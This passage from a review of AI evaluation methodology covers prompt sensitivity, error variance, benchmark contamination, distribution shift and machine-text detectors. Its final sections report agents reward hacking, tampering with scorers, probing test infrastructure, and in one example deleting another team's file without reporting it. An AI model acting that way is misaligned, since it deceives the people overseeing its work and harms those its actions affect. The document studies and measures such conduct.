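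Human checks supported the judge's decisions. They also showed that on 27% of the sampled questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can still stay stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, so their scoring method may also explain part of their result.

Some prompt changes still lower the accuracy of newer models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the letter of the right answer on six multiple-choice tests. They altered the questions with typos, extra spaces and split or merged words, while keeping the information needed to answer. The worst of these alterations lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 for Claude. The worst paraphrase lowered it by 5.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.4 for Claude.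 GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not apply to normal use.

A single alteration also changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change. The rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9 after splitting words, but only about 0.65 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the question.

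Training data may be one cause. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers train models on separate batches of data, each with its own style, and that models learn to connect each style with the behaviour in that batch. They found unintended behaviours in models such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1. In one example, a model rejects true facts when a question has a particular format.

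Giving models tools can make comparisons less stable even as it makes the models more accurate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested six open models with five wordings. If $D_{ab}(w)$ is model $a$'s accuracy minus model $b$'s under wording $w$, their measure of stability is

$$S_{ab} = \max_w D_{ab}(w) - \min_w D_{ab}(w).$$

For questions about molecules, a program could calculate the answer. The median $S_{ab}$ was 2 points when the prompt included the program's result, but 17 points when the models had to call the program themselves, because some models called it less often under certain wordings. When the three model families tested used their own tool-calling format instead of plain text, having to call the program did not detectably increase $S_{ab}$.

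### Separating items, runs and prompts

The word "seed" can refer to generating test items rather than to training. In *DERELAB* (2026), each of 20 seeds produced a new set of test items for the same eight models. For five models, the standard deviation of accuracy was under 4% of the mean. This is good evidence that the choice of items mattered little, but it doesn't show how much retrained versions of the models would differ.

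A report should therefore state what the researchers repeated and how many times. If variation between $R$ training runs, $P$ prompts and $n$ items acts independently, the standard error of the average accuracy is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}.$$

Suppose runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and prompts of 2, and 1,000 items contribute an error of 1 point.

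| Runs | Prompts | Items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.9 |

Using ten times as many items hardly helps when there is only one run and one prompt.

The terms to include in the formula depend on the decision. A researcher comparing two training methods needs to include the variation between runs. A hospital buying one finished model can leave it out because the model's weights are fixed, but the hospital should test that specific model instead of relying on an average over other runs. The prompt term is needed if users write their own questions, but not if the product always uses one fixed prompt.

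The mean can hide bad runs, so researchers should also publish the range or the worst run. Both depend on the number of runs. On the HANS items where the word rule fails, the worst of 100 models scored 5%, but the worst of five would average about 14%. In a paired evaluation, researchers should calculate each run's gap before summarising the gaps across runs. Reporting only the best run would add the selection luck described earlier.

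Romanou and colleagues separate prompts from items in another way. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance over all items and prompts is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ reflects some items being harder than others and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects the same item being right under one prompt and wrong under another. Prompts accounted for more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Each prompt had only one run, so these shares also include any randomness in the models' answers.

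Prompts can account for a large share of the variance without changing the overall score much. Suppose a model always gets 600 of 1,000 items right, and gets each of the other 400 right under a random half of the prompts. Prompts then account for 62.5% of the variance, but accuracy stays near 80%, with a standard deviation across prompts of only 1 point.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

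In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the questions in a test, while *generalised accuracy* is its accuracy over the larger population of similar questions that the test represents.

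The estimates may be almost the same, but their errors differ. Suppose a test has $n$ questions and the model answers each one $k$ times. Let $W$ be the average variance between answers to the same question, and $B$ the variance between questions in the model's chance of being right. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}^2 = \frac{W}{nk}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalised}}^2 = \frac{B + W/k}{n}.$$

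If a model is always right on 150 of 200 questions and always wrong on the other 50, its benchmark accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of zero. Its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder. Asking the same questions again can't reduce that error. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

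NIST also recommends considering *generalised linear mixed models*, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy when applied to 22 frontier language models on three tests, but they require extra assumptions. They can also show differences between tasks with the same average. Language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to any one table problem were more consistent.

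Generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test set, so it doesn't predict performance under distribution shift. In a paired evaluation, the in-distribution and shifted test sets each have their own benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy.

### What evaluators should disclose

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of public institutes, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. It also asks them to describe the data and scoring, the model's version and settings, the prompts, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The institute says its advice is consistent with AI 800-2, the draft guidance on benchmark practice that the US agency NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated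 Benchmark Evaluations*.

The institute advises against publishing dangerous technical information or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. It also suggests keeping part of each test set private so that developers can't train on it.

The paper recommends including confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. This interval describes generalised accuracy because it accounts for how the score could vary with a different set of similar questions. It doesn't account for variation from other prompts or training runs.

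The institute also warns that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no reason to prefer either model, but a paired comparison can still show a difference between them. If a second model got the same 83 questions right and eight more, the two intervals would still overlap, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.008.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that combines information about the test, the model and the run. The record links each score to a specific part of a test and a scoring rule, and flags missing settings, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result. A recorded prompt lets others repeat the test, but they need results from several prompts to judge how much the score depends on the wording.

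Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule. They filled in the cards from existing databases, so some missing settings may appear in the original publications. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

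## Models in use: new questions, new users and new hospitals

Evaluators who test a model they didn't train often don't know which test items come from its training distribution. If a language model has learned from much of the web, almost any public question could count as in-distribution (ID), and the training data may contain a well-known test along with its answers. Evaluators therefore usually compare scores on an old benchmark with scores on a fresh copy, which has new questions written in the same way, or an altered copy, which has changed versions of the old questions. The old benchmark stands in for the ID test set, although the model may have trained on its examples, which should have been kept out of training.

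A model may score lower on the new questions because it memorised the old answers, because it applied a familiar method where that method no longer works, or because the new questions are harder.

### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a new set of problems to match it, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. People wrote the problems without help from language models, matching the number of steps in GSM8k's solutions. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. After further checks, they kept 1,205 problems with answers about as large as GSM8k's and called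 the set GSM1k.

They also tested whether the copy was equally hard. Shown four GSM8k problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 of the new ones. The new problems were therefore no harder for people, so a drop in a model's score must be explained some other way.

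Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is about 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop isn't noise, though a 2-point drop could be. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half the new problems.

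To test whether the models had memorised GSM8k, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the benchmark's test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Mixtral-8x22b and its Instruct version had similar drops, although the first assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and the second assigned it the highest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions were only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8k score. Picking by score inflates the GSM8k result even if no question has leaked, just as choosing a configuration on a shifted test set inflates the result on that set.

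Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. The company is unlikely to have removed GSM8k from the training data of that model alone, so the researchers think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

### Small changes that break the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a different method despite looking almost the same as the original. Neither version has the same answer as the original, so a model that repeats the old answer is always wrong.

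In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a random order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now have sat between the other two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

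The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple versions help to detect memorised answers, especially because some of the 279 problems came from MATH's public training set and the others from its test set. After a simple change, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Both groups had the same kind of change, so difficulty can't explain the contrast, and MetaMath must have relied on having seen the training problems. o1-mini's score barely moved on the training problems, from 93.9% to 93.3%, and rose slightly on the test problems.

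The hard versions lowered o1-mini's accuracy by 16.5 points compared with the simple versions, but they also demand more mathematics, which makes the drop harder to interpret. The researchers therefore read 20 of its wrong solutions and attributed 40% of them to reusing the original problem's method or assumptions. With only 20 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that models misapply methods. Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the hard version. This corrected 24 to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also caused new errors equal in number to 18 to 40% of the earlier ones. The models had answered those questions correctly without the solution, so the questions weren't too hard for them.

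### Programming agents and hidden rules

The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than these, and evaluators now often test them as agents that write software. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks, written from scratch, that agents work on without internet access. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updates the automatic checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the results of rerunning both versions of the tasks with two current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

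With 89 tasks, these drops are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors by a cautious calculation that ignores the pairing of old and new tasks. They are probably real, but their cause is less certain, because the altered tasks may be somewhat harder and the comparison has no equivalent of GSM1k's checks with people.

A model's output sometimes shows that it has memorized parts of a test. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks at a computer's command line and grades the results with hidden tests. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found hidden-test rules like these in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

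A model could guess some of these rules from general knowledge, since singers' usual ranges are well known. To rule out guessing, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), whose audit the paper repeats, edited the task so that it contradicted the hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule anyway.

### Whole test sets in the training data

A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, continues whatever text it receives. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four such models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing. After answering, some wrote out the next questions in the test set. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, with its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

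They then rescored the models, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first of the four models to last. The lower score doesn't estimate how ERNIE would do on new questions. The last column below gives its accuracy on the items that didn't leak, which is the rescored accuracy divided by those items' share of the total.

| Benchmark | Leaked (%) | Original score | Leaked items counted wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
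|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | about 100 (six items) |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the items it hadn't reproduced. It may have been able to solve most of these problems anyway, or it may have memorised the other answers too without writing them out. The rescoring shows how much of the score could have come from recall, but measuring the actual amount requires fresh questions.

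Other checks hide part of a test item and ask the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models guessed hidden parts of newly generated questions much less often than those of existing benchmarks. The models still guessed some of the new questions correctly, perhaps because of patterns in the answer options, so a correct guess alone doesn't prove that a question leaked. Even when a benchmark is new, an agent that can go online may look up the answers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that find answers on the web during the test.

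### When the new test is harder

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* then compared models' results on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and the article suggests that some mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier, possibly contaminated tests.

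The comparison can't show whether the model scored lower because it had memorised tasks in one benchmark or because the other benchmark was harder, since nobody matched the two for difficulty. A model that solves 39% of moderately hard tasks may fail every very hard one without having memorised anything.

The same caution applies to new versions of a benchmark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives six models' scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of its programming test. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving from third place to last. Version 2.0 has stricter grading, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. SWE-2 may have been too closely tuned to the old version, or it may be weaker on large tasks.

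### New users

New questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask in practice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Its method, LENS, divides the requests by time, region or user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote), then pairs training data from one part with test requests from another, giving 192 pairs. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small language models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

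For each pair, they took a model trained on the old users' requests and a comparison model trained on the new users' requests, much like those for wheat in WILDS. Both answered 100 requests from the new users, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The *loss rate* is the share of these comparisons that the model trained on the old users lost, not a fall in accuracy. It averaged 73%.

| What changed | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of requests |
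|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The last column uses MAUVE, where a score of 1 means that two sets of texts are alike. Pairs of random samples from all the English requests averaged 0.96.

If two equally good models tied as often as in the first row, each would lose about 40% of the contests, so the 44% loss rate for time is a small disadvantage. The loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the replies were, because a slightly clumsier reply and a useless one both count as one loss.

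New users appear to hurt performance far more than the passing of time, but much of that difference may come from the study's design. The comparison model is trained only on requests from the new users when the groups or regions differ, but on requests from every month up to and including the test month when the time differs. For month 7, counting from 0, only about an eighth of those requests come from the test month, so the two models have learned from similar data. This may be why the change of user group produced twice the loss rate even though its requests were more similar.

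The comparison model may also have an unfair advantage. Frequent users often sent the same template with small variations. The researchers kept identical requests from appearing in both the training and test data, but they did not separate requests by user, so the comparison model could have trained on near-copies of the test requests. Language may also contribute to the regional result, since one published example from Paris is in French even though the researchers tried to keep only English.

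Some of the pattern fits a real effect of shift. Models lost more often as the delay between training and test grew, and a model trained on requests from Tokyo lost only 77% of its contests on requests from California, which were unusually similar to Tokyo's. But the study covers only briefly fine-tuned models with at most 14 billion parameters. It also doesn't report how each model did on its own users, so it shows that data from the new users helps but doesn't measure the gap discussed so far.

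### A new hospital

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

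The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's own figures were between 76% and 83%. The results may not be fully comparable, because they come from different records and could be based on different ways of counting sepsis cases.

With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. It would have missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics promptly, so the model rarely detected sepsis before the doctors did.

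How useful an alert is depends on how common the disease is. If a share $\pi$ of patients have sepsis, the model flags a share $s$ of them, and it also flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $s$ is 33% and $f$ is 17%, which gives the 12% above. At a hospital with half as much sepsis, only 6% of the model's alerts would be correct, even if $s$ and $f$ stayed the same. This is label shift, and the 63% figure wouldn't reveal it, because it comes from comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, however rare sepsis is.

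### Detectors of machine-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text have a similar problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model RoBERTa as a detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human-written texts. Results on the benchmark a detector was trained on are in bold.

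| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | **99.9** | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE (ten kinds of text) | 52.9 | **80.1** | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID (theses and abstracts) | 83.2 | 3.5 | **92.4** | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE (five kinds of text) | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | **78.4** |

How well a detector transfers depends on the test set as well as the detector. The MAGE detector caught 3.8% of the machine-written texts in FAID, but an average of 90% across five subjects in HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers. Results also depend on the choice of score. The MIRAGE detector ranked a machine-written FAID text above a human one 92% of the time, but caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the strict threshold.

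Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. An evaluator needs human texts from a new benchmark to find the threshold that flags 1% of them. A school or publisher is more likely to keep its original threshold.

Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. The detectors gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays of an unfamiliar kind, ten of them machine-written, using a detector with the same error rate. It would flag about 54 of the 90 essays that students wrote themselves. Even if it also flagged all ten machine-written essays, about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

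Training on several pooled benchmarks didn't solve the problem. A little labeled data from the new kind of text helped more. With ten human-written and ten machine-written examples, a method that combines the original detector with an adapted one raised the average share of machine-written texts caught at the strict threshold from 59% to 69%. The researchers chose this method because it did best in these tests, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

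### One cheating rate for 25 scenarios

Safety evaluators face the same question when they test how an agent behaves. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives each of 20 models one rate for *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

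A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. One agent cheats far more than the other on these scenarios, so a company whose work resembles the scenarios has good reason to prefer the agent that cheats less.

A model's overall cheating rate doesn't show which scenarios it cheats in. Gray Swan reports a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. A model could get that rate by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or by cheating in 8% of the runs of every scenario. In the first case, a user could avoid the cheating by not giving the agent those two kinds of task, but that wouldn't work in the second.

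These two patterns also support different predictions about new scenarios. If the model cheats in only 2 of 25 scenarios, and the 25 are a random sample of some larger population, it could cheat in anywhere from about 2% to 25% of that population. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't narrow this range. Even a model that cheated in none of the 25 might cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

The average also mixes different kinds of misconduct. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it, which is a different risk from faking a test result.

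Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't leak into training data, as HumanEval's problems did. Developers can still train on scenarios of the same general type, which can lower a measured rate without improving behaviour elsewhere, as Anthropic found with its blackmail tests.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, one of which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Under that prompt, cheating fell from about a third of runs to under a tenth. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure. A cheating rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for a company that writes its own prompt.

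The news headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) goes beyond the result by claiming that such cheating predicts trouble when more is at stake. That is a prediction about a shift, so a single cheating rate from ordinary tasks can't test it. Evaluators would need pairs of scenarios that offer the same chance to cheat and differ only in the stakes. They could then check whether the models that cheat most when the stakes are low also cheat most when they are high.

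### Records from use and controlled tests

Unlike a designed test set, hospital records can show how common sepsis is on real wards, how many alerts the staff would have to handle, and whether doctors had already acted. The makers of a test set choose its mix of cases, so it can't show the mix a model will be used on. Records from use can also contain problems that nobody thought to test for.

But records rarely show why a model failed. Michigan's patients, laboratory routines and way of recording care may all differ from those behind Epic's figures, and nobody can tell from the 63% which of these differences mattered. With MATH-Perturb, by contrast, the researchers know exactly what they changed in each problem, but not how often people ask questions with such changes.

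Some shifts arise only because people use the model. For example, a programming agent that maintains software for months has to work on code it wrote earlier. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, recreated this with sequences of three tasks from 50 real software projects. Each agent attempted the same later task twice, with the same tests, starting once from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes.

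Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from developers' code. The difference grew to 14.0 points when the earlier tests also had to pass. In two-thirds of the cases that started from an agent's own code, the code already failed some of the earlier tests, and only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing. A benchmark that always starts from developers' code would not measure this loss, and in ordinary usage records it would be hard to separate from the difficulty of the later tasks.
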